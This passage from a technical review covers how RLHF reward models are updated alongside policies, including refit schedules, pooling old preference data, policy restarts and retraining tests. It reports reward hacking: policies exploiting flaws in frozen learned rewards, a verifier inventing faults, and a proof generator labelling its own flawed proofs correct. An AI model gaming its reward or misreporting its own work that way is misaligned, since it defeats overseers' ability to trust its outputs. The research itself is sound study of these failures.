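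Here p_φ(Y ≻ Y′) is the reward model's predicted chance that Y wins, and ε is a small positive constant (the paper's "affirmative nudge"). The sum runs over the tokens of Y. The first term makes Y more likely if the reward model predicts a win and less likely if it predicts a loss. Since the prediction depends only on the difference between two rewards, a refit that shifts every score equally has no effect, and the method needs no value model.

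The KL penalty differs from the usual one in two ways. Its reference is an "anchor" whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's own past parameters:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

The anchor follows the policy, so the penalty slows each change without limiting the total distance the policy can move. The penalty also averages over the anchor's probabilities instead of the policy's, so it is large when the policy stops producing something the anchor still produces. If the anchor gives two tokens equal probability and the policy cuts one of them to 1 in 10,000, this version of the divergence is 3.9. The usual version can't exceed 0.69 with the same anchor. This partly protects against the premature convergence described in the previous section, but only until the anchor catches up.

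For the guided queries, the researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its parameter count by well under 5%. Each network starts with different random weights, so the networks disagree most where the labels constrain their predictions least. The simulated human compares the two answers, out of 16 for each prompt, whose predicted winner varies most across these networks. For a prompt about whether a comment on water-rich foods was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

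Asghari and colleagues measured how often the simulated human preferred each trained policy to the starting one. With guided queries, the interleaved schedule needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the result of fitting the reward once on 200,000. The schedule with 400-batch rounds would still be in its first round at 20,000 labels, which is about 312 batches. Refitting in rounds and interleaving without guidance also did much better than fitting once.

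Training the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model, worked somewhat better than fitting the reward model once but was not competitive with the interleaved schedule. One likely reason is that the second policy step relies on scores for answers nobody has compared, which a reward model can provide.

Interleaving also saves computation. Refitting on all the labels so far, in rounds of 400 batches, processes about 14,000 batches of labels over a full run, compared with 3,125 for interleaving. Halving the length of a round would roughly double the computation needed for refitting. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a way to update the reward model frequently with less computation in ordinary RLHF. The method trains a small component that feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model, and updates that component every round instead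 of retraining the whole model.

The comparison doesn't isolate update frequency, because the researchers tuned each schedule separately by trial and error, and the schedules differ in which answer pairs train the policy. The simulated human that supplied the labels also judged the results, so a policy that learned the simulated human's quirks would score well, though real people might rate its answers lower. Real people would also take longer to label answers, and an interleaved run has to wait for labels after every batch.

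The paper's largest claim is that a million labels with guided queries would match a billion with a reward fitted once. This is a projection which, for the reward fitted once, extends a two-parameter curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment.

### Why did the interleaved runs collapse?

The nudge is the small constant, described in the first section, that kept interleaved runs from collapsing after early progress. The paper doesn't test why runs collapse without it.

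The update rule offers some clues. Training uses each pair in both orders, so without the nudge the two updates add up to

$$\Big(p_\phi(Y\succ Y')-\tfrac12\Big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y|X)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y'|X)\big]$$

This pushes the losing answer down exactly as hard as it pushes the winning answer up. The nudge adds ε times the sum of the two gradients, which pushes both answers up.

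The experiment samples only from the five most likely tokens at each position, so on average this addition moves probability towards those tokens and away from all the others. If the answers were a fair sample from the policy, it would cancel out on average, like the ten-point shift in the value example. Without the addition, some of the probability taken from losing answers could move to tokens that nobody has sampled or scored, and the anchor would slowly shift the same way. Text quality could then decline even with an accurate reward model.

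This explanation is untested. If it is right, the collapse came from the policy's update rather than from an instability between two learners. One test would be to give the policy the simulated human's own scores as its reward. If the runs still collapsed, the learned reward couldn't be the cause. Another would be to track the reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs as performance starts to fall. The paper reports neither test, so the collapse is weak evidence that joint training is inherently unstable.

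### An updated reward with an outside checker

A frozen reward can also lead to a collapse. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares frozen and updated versions of the same reward model in training policies to solve mathematics problems with known answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter reward model takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct.

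A rule-based program could check the final answer instead, but it rejects some correct answers because their format is unexpected. On a test set, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones. Cooper therefore trains the policy with the learned reward and uses the program to help retrain that reward.

At each step, the policy writes 16 solutions to each problem and trains on the reward model's scores. Cooper then picks one solution the program accepts. A second language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer, and the program checks that the new version fails. Cooper trains the reward model to score the original above the rewrite. If Cooper can't make a valid pair for a problem, it skips that problem in the reward update.

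With the frozen reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy reached 58% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, then fell below 52% around step 120. Meanwhile, its training reward rose to nearly 1, as in ordinary overoptimisation. With the updated reward, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

The table gives the final accuracies, in per cent. The averages cover five sets of problems.

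| Reward for the policy | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, average | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.63 | 54.93 | 29.58 | 38.50 |
| Rule-based program | 57.55 | 57.48 | 34.20 | 42.19 |
| Learned, frozen | 29.70 | 29.17 | 20.70 | 24.80 |
| Learned, updated | 58.05 | 58.02 | 34.88 | 42.69 |

The paper gives the frozen reward's average for Qwen as 38.91, but the five scores average 29.17. The table also gives 29.70% on MATH500, while the text describes a fall to just below 52%. The paper doesn't explain this difference, though accuracy may have kept falling after step 120. By either figure, the frozen reward did much worse than the updated one.

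Cooper's advantage over the rule-based program alone averages only about half a point. That program compares solutions with reference answers, so the updated reward still depends on information the policy can't influence. The experiment supports updating a reward when reliable labels are available, but it doesn't show that a reward model can be corrected using only its own scores.

It is also unclear how the updates prevent exploitation. Hong and colleagues say the reward model adapts as the policy changes. But it is updated on correct solutions and on wrong rewrites of them, which wouldn't normally include the wrong solutions that the frozen reward scored highly. The updates therefore don't directly teach the reward model to reject those solutions. Its general accuracy also stayed near 89.7% throughout training. Perhaps the small, constant changes make it hard for the policy to exploit any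 one flaw for long. A control that kept updating the reward on solutions from the starting policy would show whether the samples need to come from the current policy.

The KL penalty may also have done unusually little to restrain the policy trained against the frozen reward. The published algorithm resets the penalty's reference policy to the current policy at every batch, so the penalty doesn't limit how far the policy moves overall.

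Frequent updates can also fail to fix a reward's errors in situations outside its training data. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studied driving policies that train on the choices of a learned critic. Before the training loop began, the critic ranked driving plans well in its training cities, but in Boston its false-positive rate rose from 0.16 to 0.38. Refreshing the critic didn't help in Boston. In the control runs, the refreshed critics' rankings there correlated with the true score at only 0.13 to 0.44, lower than before the loop. A judge kept outside the loop rejected 38 of the 45 candidate policies from the main runs and accepted none.

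### Reward updates in production models

AI companies now report training judges alongside the policy in large runs. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one used for tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters. It writes several responses, and a critic version of K2 compares them in pairs against written criteria, some of which are meant to discourage reward hacking.

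During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the critic on the policy's latest attempts at tasks that a program can check. The report describes the critic as changing "in lockstep with the policy's evolution". As in Cooper, the corrections come from outside the loop, but here they come from different tasks than the ones that need the critic. A program that checks mathematics can't detect that the critic overrates a certain style of poem. The approach depends on better judgement on checkable tasks carrying over to the others, and the section on the critic doesn't include a comparison with a frozen critic that would show whether it does.

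Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a slower schedule for mathematical proofs. In each iteration, they first trained a verifier, which lists a proof's faults and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a proof generator with the verifier as its reward model. The generator's new proofs became training data for the next verifier.

Mathematicians scored the first set of proofs. The verifier's reward was one minus the difference between its score and theirs, so it could receive the full reward for a correct score even if it had made up the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the faults were real. Adding the meta-verifier's judgement to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately the verifier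 scored proofs.

As the proofs got harder, human scoring became too slow. The team had the verifier analyse each proof many times and the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a fault. If enough analyses with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received a score of 1. The team sent the remaining proofs to experts or discarded them. In the last two iterations, this process replaced human scoring entirely, and in spot checks its scores agreed well with those of the experts.

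Repeated analyses make these labels better than those from a single reading by the same verifier. If one analysis finds a certain fault 30% of the time, at least one of eight independent analyses finds it 94% of the time. But fully automatic labelling can't correct for a fault that the verifier never notices. Work with that fault gets a perfect score every time, and the next verifier then learns to accept it.

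The final results suggest that the verifier remained useful despite any blind spots. On the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition where the best human score was 90, experts gave the model's proofs 118 of 120 points. The model chose those proofs through a long search that relied on its own verification. That search used far more computation than a single attempt, and the paper doesn't compare this update schedule with a frozen verifier.

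For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the separate scoring model DeepSeek used to train with the policy itself. The policy evaluates answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and to answer at the same time. According to the report, this makes the scores highly robust and requires only a small, varied set of human labels.

When the policy and the reward share parameters, developers can no longer set their learning speeds independently, because any update that changes how the model answers can also change how it judges. They can still adjust the mix of training examples or use a saved copy of the model as the judge. They have reason to be careful, because in DeepSeek's earlier work on proofs, when Shao and colleagues had their generator write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to label the proof correct even when the separate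 verifier easily found mistakes. They then had the verifier score the self-assessments too, and rewarded the generator for reporting its own errors.

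## What to keep from earlier rounds

Developers who refit the reward in rounds have to decide whether and how to carry over the preference data, the reward models and the policy from one round to the next. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested several options for each.

| Carried over | Least | In between | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest round's comparisons | A sample from all rounds, no larger than one round | Every comparison so far |
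| Reward models | The latest model | One model with the average parameters of all the models so far | All the models, run side by side |
| Policy | Restart from the initial checkpoint | Start between the last round's starting and final policies | Continue from the last policy |

Keeping more data from earlier rounds generally makes training steadier. Keeping the policy is riskier, because a policy that has learned to exploit one reward model starts the next round with the same behavior.

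### Why pooling damps oscillation

In the straight-line example, the best length is 1, and fitting the reward line to answers around a mean length m gives a slope of 2(1 − m). At c = 1, each refit makes the policy's mean length equal to the new slope. When each refit uses only the latest answers, the successive slopes are 2, −2 and 6, so the policy swings further and further from the best length.

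If the developer pools the comparisons from every round, the learned reward's slope is the average of the slopes from each round. The first two rounds give slopes of 2 and −2, which average to 0, so the policy returns to a mean of 0. The comparisons there give a slope of 2 again, and the three slopes average 2/3. When the policy's mean is 2/3, the new comparisons also give a slope of 2/3, so the run has reached its fixed point.

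| Round | Latest data only | Last two rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 4 | −10 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Eventually | Diverges | Repeats 2, 0, 0 | 2/3 |

Averaging the slopes is fair because each comparison pairs two answers from the same round, so it measures the slope at that round's mean. If every round supplies the same number of pairs with the same spread of lengths, a least-squares fit gives each round equal weight. The Bradley–Terry loss gives nearly the same result when the gaps in reward are small.

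Comparisons between rounds would upset this balance. Answers of length 0 and 2 have the same true reward, so a slope of 0 best fits a pair with one of each. Least squares also weights each pair by the square of its difference in length, so a few pairs like this could outweigh many from within a round.

Pooling works by shrinking the policy's steps. After the nth set of comparisons, the policy moves only 1/n of the way to where it would go if trained on the newest data alone. In the earlier section on oscillation, the policy reached the same fixed point by stopping halfway in each round.

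Pooling may not shrink the steps fast enough to prevent large early swings. With a weaker penalty of c = 0.5, the pooled run goes 0, 4, −4, 4, 0 before it settles at 0.8, and at −4 the true reward is −25. Pooling also slows a loop that was already stable. At c = 4, the pooled run is about ten times further from its fixed point after ten rounds than a run that uses only the latest data. Pooling also corrects only errors that alternate in direction. If each refit pushed the policy further in the same direction, averaging would slow that movement but not stop it.

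The convergence guarantee for repeated retraining requires a ratio below 1. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves, under slightly different assumptions, that training on the last two rounds instead of one raises this limit to about 1.155. The straight-line example improves more, because with two rounds it converges for any c above 1, while with one round it needs c above 2.

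They also prove that, for some problems in the setting of Perdomo and colleagues, no weighting of past rounds can cut the error in each round to less than half the ratio times its previous value. In a credit-scoring simulation, using two rounds of data nearly halved the change in loss that each newly deployed model caused. Adding more rounds helped less and less, while the time and memory for each refit grew in proportion to the number of rounds kept.

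### Four rounds with a simulated human

Wolf and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter policy with reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human raters. In each of four rounds, it compared two of the latest policy's answers to each of 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model from the same initial checkpoint and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They scored policies on 2,000 unseen instructions, using eight random seeds for every set-up except the one that kept only the latest data and reward model and restarted the policy, which had four.

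In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance under all three ways of handling the data. Pooling scored highest, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round.

This is good evidence for pooling, but weak evidence that old comparisons damp oscillation. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model was trained on 4,000 comparisons and the others on 1,000. The sampling option separates the effect of old comparisons from the effect of more data, because it mixes old and new comparisons but keeps the total at 1,000. It did only slightly better than using the latest data alone, so most of pooling's advantage probably came from having more data, which is also how Wolf and colleagues explain it. Runs on the latest data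 alone also improved over the first round, so there may not have been much oscillation to damp.

Pooling needs no extra labels but takes more computation. With one pass through the data per round, four rounds of training process 10,000 comparisons in total if the data is pooled and 4,000 if only the latest data is used. Over 15 rounds, pooling would process eight times as many comparisons as using only the latest data. The extra computation is small when a small reward model learns from a few thousand labels, and human labels usually cost more than the computation needed to reuse them.

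### Keeping the old reward models

A developer can also keep the old reward models and throw away their data. In the straight-line example, averaging the models' scores, averaging their parameters and pooling their data all give the same reward, because the average of several lines is the line with the average slope.

With neural networks, however, each round's reward model has to extrapolate to answers that were not in its training data. Averaging then mixes one score based on training data with several extrapolated ones. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging either the scores or the parameters gave no clear gain over using the latest model alone. Running every old model also takes more memory and time during policy training, whereas a model with averaged parameters needs no more than a single model.

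Wolf and colleagues also tried scoring each answer by the lowest reward that any of the models gave it. In the straight-line example, this rule stops the oscillation but leaves the policy no better than when it started. Once the developer has lines with slopes of 2 and −2, the lower score is −2|x|, which is highest at the starting length of 0. The policy returns to that length and stays there, with a true reward of −1.

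The rule did better in the experiment. By the fourth round, the lowest and average scores with 160-million-parameter reward models both came close to the results of pooling. A larger model presumably scores unfamiliar answers more accurately, so its old versions remain more useful. The experiment tested only two sizes, both tiny by current standards, so it's hard to know whether the trend continues.

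The gains flattened after three rounds under most methods, and no combination removed overoptimisation completely. The researchers also compared the full distributions of learned and gold rewards, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the two distributions diverged again when the policy moved far from its starting point. Average scores can hide this divergence, because the policy trains hardest on the few answers with the highest learned rewards.

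### Restarting or continuing the policy

Restarting the policy from its initial checkpoint was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Their mean gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Policies that restarted, with preference data sampled in the same way, improved in every round.

Wolf and colleagues blame the loss of variety that comes with prolonged training. Their explanation fits the earlier calculation in which a policy that almost always writes one answer learns very slowly from a corrected reward. A restart restores the variety immediately.

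The comparison changes two things, because a continued policy also gets a new reference policy for its KL penalty. The policy can therefore move further from the original model each round. But the penalty's weight was only 0.0001, so changing the reference probably mattered less than changing the starting point.

The in-between option, linear interpolation towards initialisation, averages parameters:

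$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}$$

Here π_{k−1}^init is the policy that began the previous round and π_{k−1} is the policy that round produced. Setting η = 1 starts the new round from π_{k−1}, and η = 0 starts it from π_{k−1}^init. Interpolated policies improved steadily on average and gained a lot from the larger reward model. But interpolation also failed to recover the seeds where the policy had overoptimised badly. It limits how much damage carries over to the next round, so it works best when the developer also stops each round early.

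Restarting the policy each round discards the previous round's improvements and repeats the training from the beginning. In the straight-line example with c = 4, a policy that restarts each round, with its penalty measured from the initial policy, settles at a length of only 1/3. A policy that continues from the last round, with its penalty measured from the last policy, moves through lengths of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 toward the true optimum of 1. At c = 1, however, the continuing policy alternates between 0 and 2 forever.

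The best choice of data can also depend on whether the policy is restarted or continued each round. If the continuing policy at c = 4 trains on pooled data, the old comparisons keep pushing it toward longer answers after it has passed the best length. It reaches a length of 1.52 in the seventh round before turning back. Pooling damps the oscillation of a restarted policy, but it makes this continuing policy overshoot when it would otherwise approach the best length smoothly. Wolf and colleagues didn't report enough combinations of these choices to show whether this happens with language models.

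### What Llama 2 forgot

Old data matters for the policy as well as the reward. Meta trained the early versions of *Llama 2* by rejection sampling. The latest model generated several answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected the best one to train the next version. Up to RLHF-V3, each version trained only on selected answers from the version immediately before it. V3 improved overall but was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems.

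Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions, such as V1 and V2, to the training data. It reported that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but it gave no figures, so it is unclear how much the old samples helped. The researchers had noticed that the model had become worse at rhyming by reading its outputs. The episode shows that a model can forget skills during successful training.

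Restarting each new version from the base model had not prevented this loss. The training data still came from the previous version, so an ability that was weak in those samples could get weaker again. A restart resets the policy's parameters, but anything used to train it can still carry over the previous policy's behavior.

The reward model was probably not the cause, because Meta pooled its preference data and mixed in public datasets. Meta also drew the two answers in each pair from different models, and used both the previous version and the new one when collecting labels. This let Meta check for regressions without extra work, and supplied some of the comparisons that are lost when a policy converges too early.

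*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds in which Meta trained the reward model on all the available preference data, but trained the policy with DPO mainly on the latest batches. Meta did this to keep the policy's training pairs close to what it currently writes. Each round also included broad supervised training before DPO, which may have protected older abilities, though Meta didn't test this.

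### Fifteen versions in production

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record, covering 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each new reward model was trained on every batch of preference data collected up to that point. The table gives the percentage of human choices between answers in existing conversations that each of four successive reward models predicted correctly.

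| Reward model's latest data (2024) | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The later models lost almost no accuracy on old batches, which is what pooling should achieve. But they did poorly on each batch they had not yet seen, where guessing would score 50%. Old data can therefore preserve a reward model's accuracy on earlier batches, but the model still needs labels on the new policy's answers. The table doesn't include a reward model trained only on the latest batch, so it can't show how much accuracy on old batches such a model would have lost.

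The batches were compatible partly because Meta kept its instructions to labellers nearly constant, according to Nie and colleagues. If those instructions had changed, the pool would have contained contradictory labels for similar answers.

Training the policy on prompts from conversations with the latest model, instead of with earlier versions, raised a measure of how much people used the characters by 10.6%. Meta's goal was engagement, which isn't necessarily good for users.

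Version 12 overoptimised the learned reward. The reward model scored version 12's answers above the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts but only 43.7% of internal test prompts, and the same engagement measure fell by 2.9%. Meta then aimed to keep the learned win rate below 65%, and engagement rose again in versions 13 to 15. Training for these models starts from a Llama 3.1 checkpoint, so version 13 didn't inherit version 12's parameters. The recovery fits the results of Wolf and colleagues, but Meta also changed its data and its labelling guidelines for emoji, which version 12 had overused, so the restart may not have caused it.

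### Old mistakes in the pool

Pooling data across rounds keeps the bad labels along with the good ones. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested pooled data and policy restarts on a model with an unwanted bias that RLHF amplifies. In each round, the best policy so far wrote four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. The researchers added these rankings to the existing data, trained a new reward model, and retrained the policy from its initial checkpoint.

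The bias spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth, and the method largely suppressed it only in the fifth, with some loss of answer quality. The researchers attribute the improvement to a cleaner dataset, with fewer pairs in which only the preferred answer showed the bias.

The early labels may have delayed the correction. If all rounds were the same size, the first would still supply a fifth of the data in round five. Discarding it could speed up the correction but would also remove useful comparisons, and the study didn't test this. Where developers know which labels are bad, deleting only those is an obvious compromise.

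### Updating the reward without new labels

Collecting human comparisons in every round is slow, so some methods generate the new comparisons automatically. Old data can then also anchor the reward model, which would otherwise learn only from comparisons generated in its own training loop.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy once, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and grouped answers with the same meaning. When one group was large enough, they treated an answer from it as better than an answer from outside it. They refitted the reward on these pairs together with the original preference data, then restarted the policy. Its win rate against a fixed reference model rose from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated judges and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human judges. The gains are modest, and the method assumes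 that the policy's most common answer is its best, which would be false if the policy had converged on a bad answer.

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first train the policy using the current reward model. They then pair an answer from the policy before this update with one from after it, and label the newer answer as better. In each round, they retrain the reward model from its base version on these pairs.

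In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method used about 60,000 prompts, a third of them to update the reward model. It raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.1% to 54.1%. Repeated DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, although it used all the prompts for the policy. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, also rose from 84.7 to 87.0.

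The best training data for the reward model was a mixture of these before-and-after pairs and older pairs, which the base reward model had labelled in the first policy update. Using only the older pairs lowered the policy's win rate by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard. Using only the before-and-after pairs hurt the policy less, but made the reward model slightly worse. Shi and colleagues suggest that the old pairs prevent forgetting while the new ones follow the policy's changes. Both kinds come from models inside the loop, so neither adds new human judgement.

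The assumption that newer answers are better fails when the policy has overoptimised. In the straight-line example at c = 1, the first update moves the policy from 0 to 2, where the true reward is the same as at 0. Mutual-Taught would still label the longer answers as better and push the policy further. Its filter removes a pair only when the current reward model scores the new answer much lower than the old one, so it can't catch a new answer that the reward model overrates.

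When Shi and colleagues ran the whole procedure a second time, they used the trained models only to generate data and restarted training from the base models to avoid overfitting to the same prompts. Both the policy and the reward model improved further. As with Llama 2, the next round reused the old models' output but not their parameters.

The method also keeps the previous policy as a fallback. After each policy update, the reward model compares the new policy's answers with the old policy's, and training stops if the new policy wins less than 60% of the time. In a test with four updates, the policies' win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 34.7%, 41.0%, 44.9% and 40.3%. The reward model preferred the fourth policy's answers to the third's only 57.7% of the time, so training stopped and the researchers went back to the third policy. A rule that accepted any win rate above 50% would have kept the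 fourth policy, which did worse on AlpacaEval 2.

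## Learned rewards that cannot train a new policy

Developers may also want to reuse the reward model after joint training, for example to train a larger policy. They can check whether it is good enough with the retraining test, in which they freeze the final reward model, train a fresh policy on it and measure that policy's true reward.

Most papers report only the performance of the policy that trained alongside the reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the final reward can do much worse, because it misses the series of earlier rewards that the original policy learned from.

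### How a good run can leave a poor reward

The straight-line example, where the best length is 1, shows how this happens. The table's first policy is the one from the previous section that continues from round to round at c = 4, with each refit using only the latest answers. The last two columns show a new policy trained the same way, but always on the final slope, 0.25.

| Round | Learned slope | First policy's length | True reward | Fresh policy's length | True reward |
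|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.06 | −0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.06 | 0.13 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0.19 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.94 | −0.004 | 0.25 | −0.56 |

The first policy converges smoothly. As it nears the best length, longer answers are barely better than its current ones, so the fitted line becomes almost flat. That line is accurate for the first policy but gives a new policy very little to learn from. Training the new policy for longer doesn't fix this, because the line has no peak. The new policy would reach the best length in round 16 and keep lengthening its answers, and by round 32 its true reward would be back at −1.

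A GAIL discriminator is the extreme case, since it ideally gives every action the same reward once the policy matches the expert.

Until the fresh policy passes the best length, the final line ranks its answers correctly but is too flat for the policy to learn quickly. Razin and colleagues prove a related result for fixed rewards. Even when the true reward is the same, two starting policies can need different reward models, because a reward that clearly separates one policy's likely answers may give the other's almost equal scores. A failed retraining test therefore doesn't prove that the reward ranks behaviour wrongly.

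### Longer training in HalfCheetah

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues ran the test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. Its true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for forceful actions. A simulated human compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. The researchers kept the number of comparisons constant and varied how long the policy trained between rounds, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each total, they ran joint training ten times, then trained five fresh policies on each final reward with the same algorithm and settings.

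Longer training raised the first policy's true return but lowered the fresh policies' true return. A developer who evaluated only the first policy would have chosen the setting that produced the worst learned rewards.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the labelled data was concentrated in high-reward behaviour. In one run with 8 million steps, most of the compared clips showed the robot already doing well. In a run with 1 million steps, the clips covered good and bad behaviour more evenly. A fresh policy starts out moving at random, so training it requires a reward that scores slightly better stumbling above slightly worse stumbling.

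The schedule makes this plausible. The human compares clips every 20,000 steps in a run of 1 million steps, and every 160,000 in a run of 8 million. If the robot took 500,000 steps to learn to run, about 1,000 of the 2,000 comparisons would come from that period in the shorter run, but only about 125 in the longer one.

The true reward is also essentially a linear function of the reward network's inputs, so the network could easily have represented it. This suggests that the problem lies in the data, but the researchers didn't test their hypothesis directly. They could have replaced some of the late comparisons from a long run with early ones, refitted the reward and checked whether new policies trained on it performed better.

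The effect did not appear in a 10 × 10 gridworld where the agent earns 10 points for reaching a corner. With longer training, the first and fresh policies both improved and then levelled off, and the fresh ones did slightly better. Beyond 400,000 steps, the learned reward moved further from the true one, as measured by EPIC, a distance measure that ignores some differences that don't affect the best policy, such as scale, but the fresh policies did not get worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the first policy either finds the best behaviour for each reward or never explores enough to learn anything, so a gradual decline is unlikely. The evidence that longer training harms the reward therefore comes from a single environment.

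### Spurious high scores in a two-room gridworld

Another of their experiments shows a different failure. The agent moved around a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and it earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first policies mostly stayed there, so few comparisons covered the outer room. The reward network's scores for the outer room were largely arbitrary, and some were higher than any score in the inner room. The grid was small enough for the researchers to compute a near-optimal policy for the final reward without training one.

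The experiment used 20 seeds. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. With an ensemble that averaged the scores of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its first policy. The first policies performed about the same either way, so the usual evaluation, which tests only those policies, would have missed the benefit.

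A hypothetical example shows why averaging helps. Suppose the outer room has 200 squares that no comparison covers, and a network's scores there vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. If the inner room's score is 2 points above the average of those squares, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them scores higher than the inner room. Averaging the scores of five independent networks cuts the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to less than 0.1%.

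But networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If the correlation between their errors on each square is 0.5, the chance is still 63%. Averaging also can't remove an error that is consistent with the labels. For example, the Online-RLHF system rewarded repeated visits to the same tomato even though it had five reward networks.

McKinney and colleagues used a single network in HalfCheetah, so they don't show whether an ensemble would have helped there. They warn that ensembles and shorter training may not work at a larger scale.

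### Loopholes in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an earlier version of the test on nine Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained policies on expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly from a simulated human with access to the game score. They then froze the reward from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

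Training a new policy on the frozen reward did not do significantly better than joint training in any game, even though using a finished reward from the best run should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent exploited flaws in the learned reward, which rose while the game score collapsed.

Ibarz and colleagues conclude that joint training isn't inherently a problem. When people keep labelling, an agent that exploits a flaw in the learned reward soon produces clips of itself doing so, and comparisons of those clips correct the reward. During joint training, Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in score while the learned reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent exploitation only when the reward was frozen.

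A fresh policy starts from scratch and also trains on one unchanging reward for much longer than a jointly trained policy does. The retraining test doesn't separate the effects of these two disadvantages. In the joint Atari runs, each version of the reward lasted 100,000 steps before the next update. The agent with the frozen reward had up to 50 million steps to find flaws in a single version.

The Atari failures look like ordinary overoptimisation, whereas McKinney and colleagues attribute HalfCheetah's to poor guidance early in training. A developer could distinguish the two causes by continuing to train the first policy on the frozen learned reward. If that policy's true reward also falls, the learned reward is exploitable. If its true reward holds steady while fresh policies fail, the learned reward probably gives untrained policies too little guidance.

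Hong and colleagues froze the initial reward, so their result doesn't show whether the final, updated reward could have trained a new policy.

### Rewards that mostly passed

Other jointly trained rewards have worked better for training new policies. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained new policies on rewards learned with PEBBLE. On a two-legged walking task, the new policies usually did slightly worse than the original ones. On a four-legged task, they did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of labels.

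The paper's own method, REED, also trains part of the reward network to predict what happens after each action, using all of the robot's experience, including the unlabelled parts. On the four-legged task, new policies trained on REED rewards matched the first policies at 200 labels and beat them with more labels. Metcalf and colleagues take this as a sign that REED rewards are less prone to overfitting, which fits the idea that narrow data causes the failures.

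Their set-up also differed from the HalfCheetah one in ways that may have helped. They kept PEBBLE's unlabelled exploration phase, which McKinney and colleagues left out, and used three reward networks instead of one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the rewards produced by PBRR, a method that learns a correction to a handwritten reward. They used three new seeds, and the policies performed near-optimally in the traffic, pandemic and glucose-monitoring simulations. They then kept training for longer than PBRR had trained its own policies. Performance stayed the same in traffic control and improved in the pandemic simulation, but eventually got worse in glucose monitoring, where the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes.

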